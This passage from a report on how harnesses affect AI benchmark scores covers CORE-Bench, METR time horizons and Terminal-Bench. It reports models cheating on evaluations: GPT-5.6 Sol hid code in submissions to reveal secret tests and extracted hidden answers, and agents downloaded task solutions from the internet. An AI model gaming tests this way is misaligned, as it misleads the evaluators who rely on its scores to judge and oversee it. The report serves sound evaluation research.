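| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 100% | 82.1% | +7.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% (Codex) | 51.3% | 84.6% | −12.8 |

For Opus 4.5, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent fell from 16 tasks to three. The old tasks and grading may have lowered CORE-Agent's score more than Claude Code's, or the later runs may have had better conditions. With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent beat Claude Code and solved every task. If CORE-Agent's instructions were the same as in 2025, this result is evidence against the idea that they hold back strong models in general.

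CORE-Agent won under unequal conditions, though. It had five hours per task, while the other harnesses had 45 minutes. Across both Opus models, five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts. In one, Opus 4.6 had fixed a bug and computed the right answer, but time ran out before the system collected it. The reasoning settings favoured Claude Code, where both Opus models ran with extended reasoning, while in CORE-Agent they ran without it.

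GPT-5.4 scored almost 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex, where it reached 94.9% at the same medium reasoning setting. It scored 84.6% in OpenCode, which is also a third-party harness, though at a higher reasoning setting. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from CORE-Agent in particular rather than from using a third-party harness.

The developers' remaining lead is smaller. Their harnesses beat OpenCode for all three models, by three to five tasks out of 39. Either tuning or better engineering could explain this, and none of the gaps is large enough to be reliable on its own.

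In the logs, agents read figures far more often in CORE-Agent than in the developers' harnesses. An agent can often get an answer from the code's printed output, or it can produce the figure and have a vision model read it. GPT-5.4 read figures in 56% of its CORE-Agent runs and 1% of its Codex runs, and Opus 4.5 did so in 62% of its CORE-Agent runs and 3% of its Claude Code runs. Reading a figure worked 93% of the time when the paper's code had run cleanly, but only 47% when the agent had abandoned the original code and fallen back on a figure. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's deficit to such fallbacks.

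Repairing the original code also worked better than replacing it. Agents succeeded in 95% of the 269 cases where they found the cause of an error and made a targeted fix, compared with 68% of the 59 cases where they rewrote the code from scratch. Agents may rewrite more often when a task is harder, but the difference was about the same on the 26 tasks where both approaches occurred. Runs in Codex used targeted fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. A third party could try to encourage targeted fixes with a few lines of instructions, without retraining the model.

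Two harnesses can get the same score by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For each task, Opus 4.5 succeeded in at least one harness, and so did GPT-5.4. Choosing the best harness for each task would therefore give both models 100%, but this requires knowing the results in advance. Part of the improvement would also be luck, as in any best-of-several score.

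A developer's harness can also get worse for an older model. Nadgir and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 in two versions of Codex, and its accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 than in the later 0.130.0. In the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. An outsider who tested GPT-5.1 in the newer Codex would have underestimated it, even with OpenAI's own harness.

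### Shortcuts and new fields

Of the original 45 tasks, 20 had answers that an agent could get without reproducing the paper. One question asked for the label of the blue line in a plot, which an agent could guess from a common plotting library's default colour order. An agent could answer another by counting the rows in a data file that came with the paper.

These shortcuts may have inflated the original 95.5% somewhat, but they don't explain why it was so high. After the corrections, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code still scored 89.7%, and the best set-ups of other models scored between 97% and 100%.

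To see whether the ability carries over to other fields, Nadgir and colleagues built a second set of 19 tasks, mostly in engineering and physics. They tested 12 Codex set-ups that differed in OpenAI model, reasoning setting and number of subagents. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%, and they concluded that the near-perfect performance transfers.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The researchers looked for faulty tasks among those the same 12 runs had failed and removed five, which raises those runs' scores. Their test for differences among the top five set-ups would have treated a gap of up to 28 points as no difference. The tasks are also the same kind of work in new subjects. Because the researchers used only Codex, the results can't show whether a developer's harness keeps its lead in a new field.

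A small randomised study came closer to ordinary research. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, with and without GPT-5.4 in Codex. In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after the human had started it. Working without the agent took about twice as long. The team had no verified answers for these papers, so the study measures speed and the agent's independence better than correctness.

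### How far academic papers trail the best models

Specialists who publish their logs and costs built CORE-Agent. Most academic tests of AI are much less careful, and many use old models. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how old those models were. They used a language model to sort 112,303 paper records and found 18,574 papers that tested a named language model on a task in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding.

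For 12,668 of these papers, they could compare the strongest model in the paper with the strongest one available at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points (10.85 in an earlier version of the paper). Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals roughly nine months of progress. It is also somewhat larger than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which Epoch AI puts at about 8 points.

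The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor had the full text of 4,766 papers, and only 18.4% of those they could check gave a test date. For the rest, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points when they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 when they assumed a one-year delay. Among the 746 papers with a usable stated date, it was 3.52. The gap has the same direction in every version, but "about one generation behind" is accurate only under the 180-day assumption.

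Gringras and Salahshoor call this the "publication elicitation gap", but the 10.45 points depend only on which model the researchers chose, not on how well they elicited its abilities. A paper that tests the newest model with a poor prompt and no tools has a gap of zero. The figure also does not compare outsiders with developers, and Gringras and Salahshoor say it can't show whether a newer model would have changed a paper's conclusions.

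They do illustrate the effect of set-up with SWE-bench Verified, tracing a fall in score from 80.8% to 9.9% over nine successive downgrades. But three of the steps also switch to an older model, and the other six are estimates from related experiments, so the total drop does not measure the effect of the harness alone.

They also found that, among papers with full text, 21.2% of those that tested a model capable of extended reasoning stated whether it was switched on, and only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools stated whether it had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model. A low score in a typical academic paper is therefore weak evidence about a model's limits, because readers usually can't tell whether the model had the tools and reasoning that its developer would have given it.

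## METR's time horizons: developers' harnesses against an evaluator's own

Claude Code's clear win on CORE-Bench came against a harness that academics had written for that one benchmark. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, uses general-purpose harnesses across many models. In February 2026 it published a comparison of two of them with Claude Code and Codex, and the developers' harnesses did no better than METR's.

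### What a time horizon measures

METR rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, a method it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people typically need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, since an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

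METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, which cover programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. One way to write such a curve is

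p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half.

The curve relating success rate to task length is quite flat. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which puts the curve's slope, β, at roughly 0.82. If a better harness raised the model's success on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes from 50% to 60%, and β stayed the same, the 50% horizon would grow to about 4 hours 25 minutes. A modest gain from elicitation therefore looks large in hours, but so does measurement noise, with METR's 95% confidence interval for this model running from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

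GPT-5 has a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed results on the rest. A harness that only made more attempts could help with the mixed tasks, but to help with the tasks GPT-5 always fails, it would have to change how the model approaches them.

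### Four harnesses

ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, before each action, one copy of the model gives advice on strategy, several copies propose actions in parallel, and several more rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action, so it applies the best-of-several method to every step instead of to the finished answer.

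Codex is also a simple loop, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. In Claude Code, the main agent can use subagents to search a codebase or plan its next steps. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each optimised their product for their own models. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but has not tuned either of its harnesses to one company's models.

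### The February 2026 comparison

METR had already measured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. One of its researchers then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, keeping each model's token budget the same in both harnesses.

| Model | METR's harness | Developer's harness | Tokens per attempt | Samples in which the developer's harness won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
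| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% |

The last column comes from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks in a test. The researcher draws a new set of results at random from the old ones, so that some tasks appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates both horizons. After many repetitions, the share of draws in which one harness comes out ahead shows how strongly the data favour it. A share of 50.7% is a tie. A share of 14.5% leans towards Triframe by about one standard error, if the differences follow a bell curve, which is well within what chance can produce. By the usual standard, one harness would have to win about 97.5% of the draws for the difference to be statistically significant.

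The share of bootstrap samples in which one harness beats another shows the direction of the difference and how certain it is, but not its size. Claude Code could have tied with ReAct because the two are almost equally good, or because the data are too noisy to separate them. The comparison is less noisy than the wide intervals around each horizon suggest, because both harnesses ran on the same tasks, so an unusually hard set of tasks would lower both results.

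The test comes close to the matched comparison that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The researcher ran Claude Code and Codex through existing adapters for METR's test system, adding retries for requests that timed out and messages that told the agent how many tokens it had left. The researcher then read the transcripts of tasks on which the developers' harnesses did far worse, and rescored runs in which the grader had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. A language model searched all the runs for cheating, and the researcher checked the ones it flagged.

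METR still had an advantage because it had two harnesses, while Anthropic and OpenAI each had one entry. Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger METR harness for its model. However, METR normally chooses a harness on a small set of practice tasks and measures the horizon on a separate, larger set, which limits how far it can tune to the test tasks.

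In earlier trials, METR had also seen no major improvement over its own harnesses when it tried Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In April 2026 critics argued in a post on an AI safety forum that METR's chart understated what the best agents could do because METR did not test them in Claude Code or Codex. They corrected the post when readers pointed to the February results, but one of them still found those results "really surprising".

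### What a tie can hide

Two harnesses can tie because both bring out nearly everything the model can do, or because both leave much of its ability unused. METR's transcripts contain some evidence of the latter. At the end of many runs in Codex, GPT-5 wrote a short report and offered to do more, such as committing its changes to the code repository, although no user was there to answer. In one run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, noticed only at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times the agent could query a function, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the results.

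Opus 4.5 can certainly print a result, so these look like failures of habit, which a better prompt or a check in the harness might prevent. METR expects minor changes, such as urging the agent not to give up early, to make both products perform moderately better. ReAct and Triframe may have similar faults that the researcher didn't notice, because the researcher looked for cases where the products lost.

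A larger token budget would probably not have changed the result. To see whether the budget was too small, METR plotted each agent's score at every level of token use, counting unfinished runs as failures. For Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the curve had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens. METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. A different agent design might still make better use of the same tokens.

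The choice of model could matter more. OpenAI also sold GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for its Codex product, but METR used plain GPT-5 to make the comparison with Triframe direct. The researcher thought GPT-5-Codex might be much better at using Codex, but doubted it would more than double the horizon. That still leaves room for a large improvement. With the β from the earlier example, doubling the horizon would mean raising success from 50% to about 64% on tasks at the old horizon.

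Programmers using Claude Code or Codex can answer the agent's questions or stop a bad plan early, but on METR's tasks the agent works alone from start to finish. METR gives this as one reason why the products don't easily beat its own harnesses. It can't be the whole explanation, since the agents on CORE-Bench also worked alone and Claude Code won there by a wide margin. The harnesses that the products were compared with also differed, and a simple loop like ReAct gives a strong model few instructions that could hinder it.

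The February result also indicates that Claude Code and Codex are not the source of the rise in METR's chart, because METR's measurements did not rise when it switched to them. METR took most of its measurements in two general harnesses, so most of the rise must come from the models. Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026 that much of the advance probably came from tools such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from larger models. He could still be right about tools in a wider sense, because ReAct also lets the model run code and developers now train models on tasks that involve tools.

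### What OpenAI told METR about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

An outside evaluator can also ask the developer whether it knows a better set-up. For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions. In its answers, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed this was true and did not verify it independently.

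The assurance covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew about and that made a drastic difference. OpenAI could have answered honestly while withholding a technique that added five points, and the assurance can't cover methods that nobody at OpenAI had tried.

METR also tried the model in Codex and in a simple harness with autocompaction, which shortens the context automatically when it gets too long. Both seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness, and the 50% horizon was below an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own. METR could not run all the harnesses on exactly the same tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But OpenAI had made this model for Codex, which weakens the suggestion that the February result was unfavorable to Codex only because METR had picked plain GPT-5. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different ways of working.

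It also gave the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's harness use more tokens per action. The model made good use of the budget, but the benefit beyond 5 million tokens was modest.

METR had little time to do any of this. It got an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and the final one on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It produced its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November. In that time, an evaluator can check whether a familiar harness still works and compare it with one or two others, but it can hardly build a new one for the model.

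### Why the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 to over 270 hours

When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, OpenAI gave it more than assurances. It provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness. OpenAI probably wrote the guide because it thought outsiders' results depended on the set-up.

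The main problem was cheating. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol submitted intermediate versions with hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in ReAct, and Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how those attempts are scored.

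| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The spread is so wide because the longest tasks decide where the curve falls to 50%, and METR has few of them. If cheating counts as success, Sol appears to succeed on so many long tasks that the curve is still above 50% at the longest one. The formula then extends the curve to 50%, at a length far beyond what METR can measure reliably. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, counting cheating as success instead of failure had moved the estimate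 by only about an hour.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, it is unclear whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may therefore understate what the model can do, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do.

Better elicitation might narrow the range. METR believes that a harness's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. If a harness got Sol to attempt the long tasks without cheating, some of the disputed runs would become usable evidence, which could confirm the 11-hour horizon or support a much longer one. This would be a gain in elicitation even if the average score fell.

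METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its conclusion about whether OpenAI had got everything out of Sol rests partly on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

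### Longer tasks and newer models

The test suite was already running short of difficult tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the current version in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that the interval around the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released a few days after that version, ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Such a suite could easily fail to show that a harness had doubled a leading model's horizon.

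METR has since relied less on a single number. In September, it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, during ten business days of access through Anthropic's interface (METR, 2026). METR says an ordinary time-horizon measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so ten business days leave little time to work on a harness.

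*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest evidence on public models. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models kept improving quickly on work that a computer can check, but did worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

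Harnesses may help less on tasks of that kind. Much of what a harness does well, such as rerunning tests after every edit or choosing the best of several attempts, needs a quick and reliable way to tell good work from bad. If the model itself can't tell a useful test design from a useless one, Triframe's raters won't pick out the useful one either. This is an inference, and a harness that consulted a human expert might do better.

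### The dispute over METR's small returns

A commenter on an AI safety forum has also used METR's results in a wider argument about hidden capability. The commenter pointed out that METR had put a lot of effort into improving its harness on its own tasks and had beaten many of the commercial harnesses of the time, but had gained less from this than from waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. The commenter took this as some evidence that even the best harness from three years later would not have produced drastically different results, and added that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% in a fuller set-up.

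The other side replied that METR doesn't specialize in building coding agents, and that products like Claude Code and Cursor, a popular code editor with a built-in agent, exist because they get more out of the models. On this view, METR's small return reflects its effort, which is small beside a developer's, more than it reflects the models. An evaluator that doesn't compete with the best builders may reassure people without good reason.

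The February comparison addresses part of this reply. Anthropic and OpenAI build coding agents commercially, and on METR's tasks their products did no better than METR's harnesses. But neither company built its product for long tasks without a user, and METR did not test a harness from a specialist company with a large budget and a strong reason to win on such tasks. The first commenter also conceded that METR's choice of tasks matters, since the early commercial harnesses did worse than very basic ones on this kind of test.

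Comparing harness work with post-training has a further weakness, because a small team may have missed gains from software even if six months of a developer's training achieved more. The commenter was more worried about post-training, because reasoning models had shown that earlier models could do much more after further training. Outsiders usually can't retrain a model, so METR and developers of third-party harnesses would miss an ability that needs more training, and it would first appear in the developer's next release.

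## Terminal-Bench: large gains by small companies, and how many survive checking

METR did not test a harness from a company that mainly builds coding agents. Many such companies competed on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. In early 2026, several of them beat the AI developers' own harnesses by 17 to 24 points with the same model. Cheating and faulty tasks explain some of that lead, but for several models they have not so far explained a sizeable part of it.

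### Tasks in a command line

Stanford University and the Laude Institute, a research funder, run Terminal-Bench with help from nearly 100 contributors. Version 2.0 came out in November 2025 with 89 tasks. Snorkel AI, a data company, helped write them. Its archived results page, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, lists 26 tasks in software engineering and smaller groups in areas such as security, system administration and scientific computing. The builders chose tasks hard enough that the best models of the time scored below 50%.

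*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) explains that each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated software environment with the necessary files), a set of tests and a sample solution. The tests check only the container's final state, not how the agent reached it. Agents work under a time limit, usually with internet access. The standard procedure is five attempts at each task, 445 in all, and the score is the share that pass.

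Terminal-Bench comes with Terminus 2, a harness not built for any one company's models. The harness runs a simple loop in which the model types keystrokes into a terminal session and reads what appears.

### The scores that made the case for outsiders

With Claude Opus 4.6, the third-party harness ForgeCode scored 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Claude Code scored 58.0%, a gap of 23.8 points, or about 21 of the 89 tasks. A personal note titled *Terminal-Bench 2.0* concluded that Anthropic builds the best model but ships one of the weakest harnesses for it. The results tracker Wizwand lists eight other harnesses above Claude Code with this model in March 2026, including Capy at 75.3%, Droid at 69.9% and the neutral Terminus 2 at 62.9%.

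Gemini 3 Flash, a small and cheap Google model, gave a similar result. The open-source agent Dirac scored 65.2% with it, compared with 47.8% in Google's own run, according to Quimby's *Harness Leaderboards Are the New Model Leaderboards*. Junie, a closed-source agent from the software company JetBrains, had already reached 64.3%. Two teams working separately therefore scored about 17 points higher than Google with the same model, which makes a fluke unlikely.

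Dirac is a modified version of Cline, an older open-source agent. Quimby describes three changes. Most coding agents edit a file by reproducing the exact text they want to replace, and the edit fails if the model gets a space wrong. Dirac gives each line a short label computed from its contents, and the model refers to the label instead. Dirac also fetches only the functions the model needs and the code that calls them, while other agents read whole files. Its tools accept lists, so the model can read several files in one call. None of these changes is specific to Terminal-Bench. Quimby also cites a separate experiment in which the same editing method raised the scores of 15 models on editing tests by 5 to 14 points.

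LangChain, which makes open-source software for building agents, reported a rise from 52.8% to 66.5% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex. The rise is over an earlier version of LangChain's own harness, so it isn't an outside gain in the sense used here. LangChain gave no score for the same model in Codex.

### What LangChain changed

*Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes a loop that LangChain repeated several times. LangChain ran the agent on the benchmark and recorded every action. Several copies of a model then read the failed runs in parallel to look for causes, and another copy combined their findings. LangChain made specific changes to the harness before the next run. A person could check the proposed changes but did not have to.

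The most common failure was that the agent wrote a solution, reread its own code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain rewrote the instructions so the agent would plan, build, run tests and fix what failed, comparing the results with the task rather than with its own code. LangChain also added software that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task.

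Other changes gave the agent information about its surroundings. When a run starts, the harness maps the nearby folders and finds tools such as Python, so the agent doesn't have to search for them. The prompt includes a warning that automatic tests will grade the work, so the agent has to follow file paths exactly and think about unusual inputs. As time runs short, the harness prompts the agent to finish and start checking its work. The harness also counts the agent's edits to each file and, after a certain number, suggests that it reconsider its approach. In some runs, the agent had made small variations on the same broken approach more than ten times.

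Finally, LangChain changed how long the model thinks before it acts. With the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent scored 53.9% because it kept running out of time. With the next setting down, it scored 63.6%. LangChain then used the highest setting for planning and final checks and the lower one in between, and the agent scored 66.5%.

That one setting, which any customer could change, made a difference of almost ten points. Trivedy doesn't give the setting for the first run. If it was the highest, much of the 13.7-point rise may have come from avoiding timeouts, and less from the prompts and checks.

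LangChain also tuned and measured its agent on the same 89 tasks, and did not report a score on held-out tasks. Trivedy warns that changes that fit one task too closely can make results on others worse. The time warnings are a borderline case because, as Trivedy points out, real programming seldom has such strict limits. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench itself has told every agent at the start how long it has.

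### What checks of the leaderboard found

On version 2.0, entrants ran the benchmark themselves. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0 Leaderboard Submissions*, they added a folder with their settings and results to a public repository and asked the maintainers to accept it. The maintainers relied on automatic checks of the settings and on other people noticing anything odd.

The earliest known case involved time limits. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) asked OpenBlock to resubmit its agent, OB-1, because the company had changed the limits in the first version of the benchmark. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules. It reran OB-1 with the correct limits, and the agent came first again.

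OB-1 was also first on version 2.0 on 13 March 2026, when a rival developer unpacked its published software. Monk Z (2026) reports in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench* that OpenBlock had obscured the code and later deleted the key parts, though an archived copy survived. Terminal-Bench's maintainers then confirmed in their *Leaderboard Integrity Update* that the agent's program contained encrypted solutions to the tasks. They removed OB-1 from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.

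The same notice covers two more agents. Pilot, from a company called QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's tests along with the agent. QuantFlow said the tests were accidentally left over from its own testing software, and the maintainers removed the entry and invited the company to resubmit. ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a notes file called AGENTS.md. In several attempts it had downloaded the task's solution from the internet and put it in that file. The maintainers changed the scores for those attempts to zero.

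By late April, Quimby listed ForgeCode with Opus 4.6 at 79.8%, two points lower than before. If the rescoring caused the drop, it affected about nine of the 445 attempts. ForgeCode still led Claude Code by almost 22 points. But ForgeCode is missing from the top ten of the archived version 2.0 board, even though its old scores were high enough to place there. The notice includes no explanation for this.

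Quimby also noticed that ForgeCode scored between 78% and 82% with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and took this as evidence that the harness matters more than the model. Looking up solutions would also produce similar scores, since a downloaded answer works equally well for any model. The notice does not give the number of attempts involved or the models they used.

Agents can look up answers without a builder encouraging them to. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran several harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, first with internet access. In 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent fetched the official fix from GitHub, and Liu and Han discarded those runs. Other Terminal-Bench entries, including the developers' own, may therefore contain some downloaded answers.

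The maintainers responded with stricter rules. Entrants now have to supply a full record of every successful attempt, and an AI judge checks these for signs of cheating. This may not catch everything. DebugML argues that judging records one at a time misses problems visible only across many. Its tool for searching large collections of agent records, Meerkat, groups similar records and sends an agent to investigate the suspicious groups. DebugML reports that Meerkat uncovered widespread cheating by developers on a leading agent benchmark.

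Dirac passed its check. Quimby reports that the Terminal-Bench team confirmed that the run followed the rules and contained no benchmark-specific files, and that the code matched the public version.

Dirac's author, who posts on the forum Hacker News as GodelNumbering, has accused many AI companies, including the large developers, of bending the rules by publishing scores from runs with changed time limits or hardware. GodelNumbering's example is one task in OpenAI's official entry for GPT-5.5, where two of the five attempts took 75 and 80 minutes although the task's limits add up to 50. Both attempts failed, so they did not raise the score. Nobody has published an independent check of the claim.

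### Faulty tasks had held the developers back

Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1 on 6 May with repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine of them relied on something on the internet that had changed. Eight others allowed too little time, memory or processing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. In the rest, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different database language. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had found many of the faults, and its work led to 11 of the repairs.

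The repairs helped some harnesses far more than others. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports scores on both versions of the benchmark for 14 pairs of model and harness. Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%, while the same model in Terminus 2, the neutral harness, rose from 62.9% to 63.8%. Claude Code therefore went from almost five points behind Terminus 2 to more than six points ahead. With Gemini 3 Flash, Google's Gemini CLI rose from 47.4% to 56.9% and also overtook Terminus 2. The two developers' original scores, which had made outsiders look so good by comparison, were therefore too low, partly because of faults in the benchmark.

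*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports that the ranking of 19 agents hardly changed between the two versions, with a correlation of 0.958. This overall stability doesn't rule out two harnesses for the same model swapping places, which is what matters for outside gain.

The next table leaves out ForgeCode and the two agents that the maintainers removed. It compares the best remaining outside agent with the developer's harness on version 2.0, and also gives the developer's score after the repairs.

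| Model | Developer's harness, 2.0 | Best other outsider, 2.0 | Outside gain, 2.0 | Developer's harness, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.2 (Codex) | 84.7 (NexAU-AHE) | +2.5 | 83.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 73.3 (Codex) | 78.4 (SageAgent) | +5.1 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.3 (Gemini CLI) | 80.2 (TongAgents) | +18.9 | 67.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.4 (Gemini CLI) | 65.2 (Dirac) | +17.8 | 56.9 |
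| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0 (Claude Code) | 76.4 (Meta-Harness) | +18.4 | 70.1 |

For the two OpenAI models, little of the gain is left. The margins of error for GPT-5.5 are about two points on each side, and the outsider's score is the best of many. For the Google and Anthropic models, the outsiders' scores on the old, faulty tasks are still 6 to 13 points above the developers' scores on the repaired ones. The repairs would probably have raised the outsiders' scores too, which would make the real gap larger. But the outsiders had the same 89 tasks to tune on, they could use as many tokens as they liked within the time limit, and only some of them have had a public check like Dirac's. I read these figures as showing a real gain for Gemini 3 Flash and a probable one for the other two Google and Anthropic models.

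### Who leads on version 2.1

On the repaired version the developers lead almost everywhere. These scores come from the official Terminal-Bench board as it stood in July 2026.

| Model | Developer's harness | Terminus 2 | Outside gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 (Codex) | 78.2 | −5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1 (Claude Code) | 80.4 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9 (Claude Code) | 74.6 | −4.3 |
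| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7 (Claude Code) | 66.1 | −3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7 (Gemini CLI) | 70.3 | −0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3 (Gemini CLI) | 74.4 | +8.1 |

Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, so only the gaps for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are clearly larger than chance. Google is again the exception, because its harness did much worse than the neutral one with Gemini 3 Pro.

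This board can't show whether specialists still beat developers, because no specialists are on it. In July it had 13 entries, compared with 142 on the archived version 2.0 board, and they used only four harnesses (Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Terminus 2). A member of the Terminal-Bench team ran every entry. That removes the opportunity for most of the cheating described above, but it also means that most of the apparent change comes from the small companies' absence. Terminus 2 is a weak substitute for their harnesses, since it trailed ForgeCode, Capy and Droid on version 2.0.

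Terminus 2 may be a poor choice of neutral harness for some models. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 75% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. Snorkel AI lists the same model at 54.8% in Terminus 2 and 77.3% in Codex. Different reasoning settings may explain some of the 20-point gap between the minimal harness and Terminus 2, but Terminus 2 also makes the model type keystrokes into a terminal, which is unlike the tools OpenAI's models are trained with.

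The gap between Codex and Terminus 2 has shrunk with newer models, from 22.5 points for GPT-5.4 to 5.2 for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% in Codex on a later copy of the leaderboard, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) reports 87.27% for it in Terminus 2. Different testers produced the two Astra scores, so the match may be partly luck, but the trend suggests that stronger models depend less on a familiar harness.

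Developers report higher scores for their own models than the board does. According to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5, 4.6 points more than the Terminal-Bench team measured in Codex. Anthropic scored the same model at about 81% in mini-SWE-agent. To beat OpenAI's best score, an outsider has to exceed 88.0%, a figure nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced on the official board.

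### Later versions

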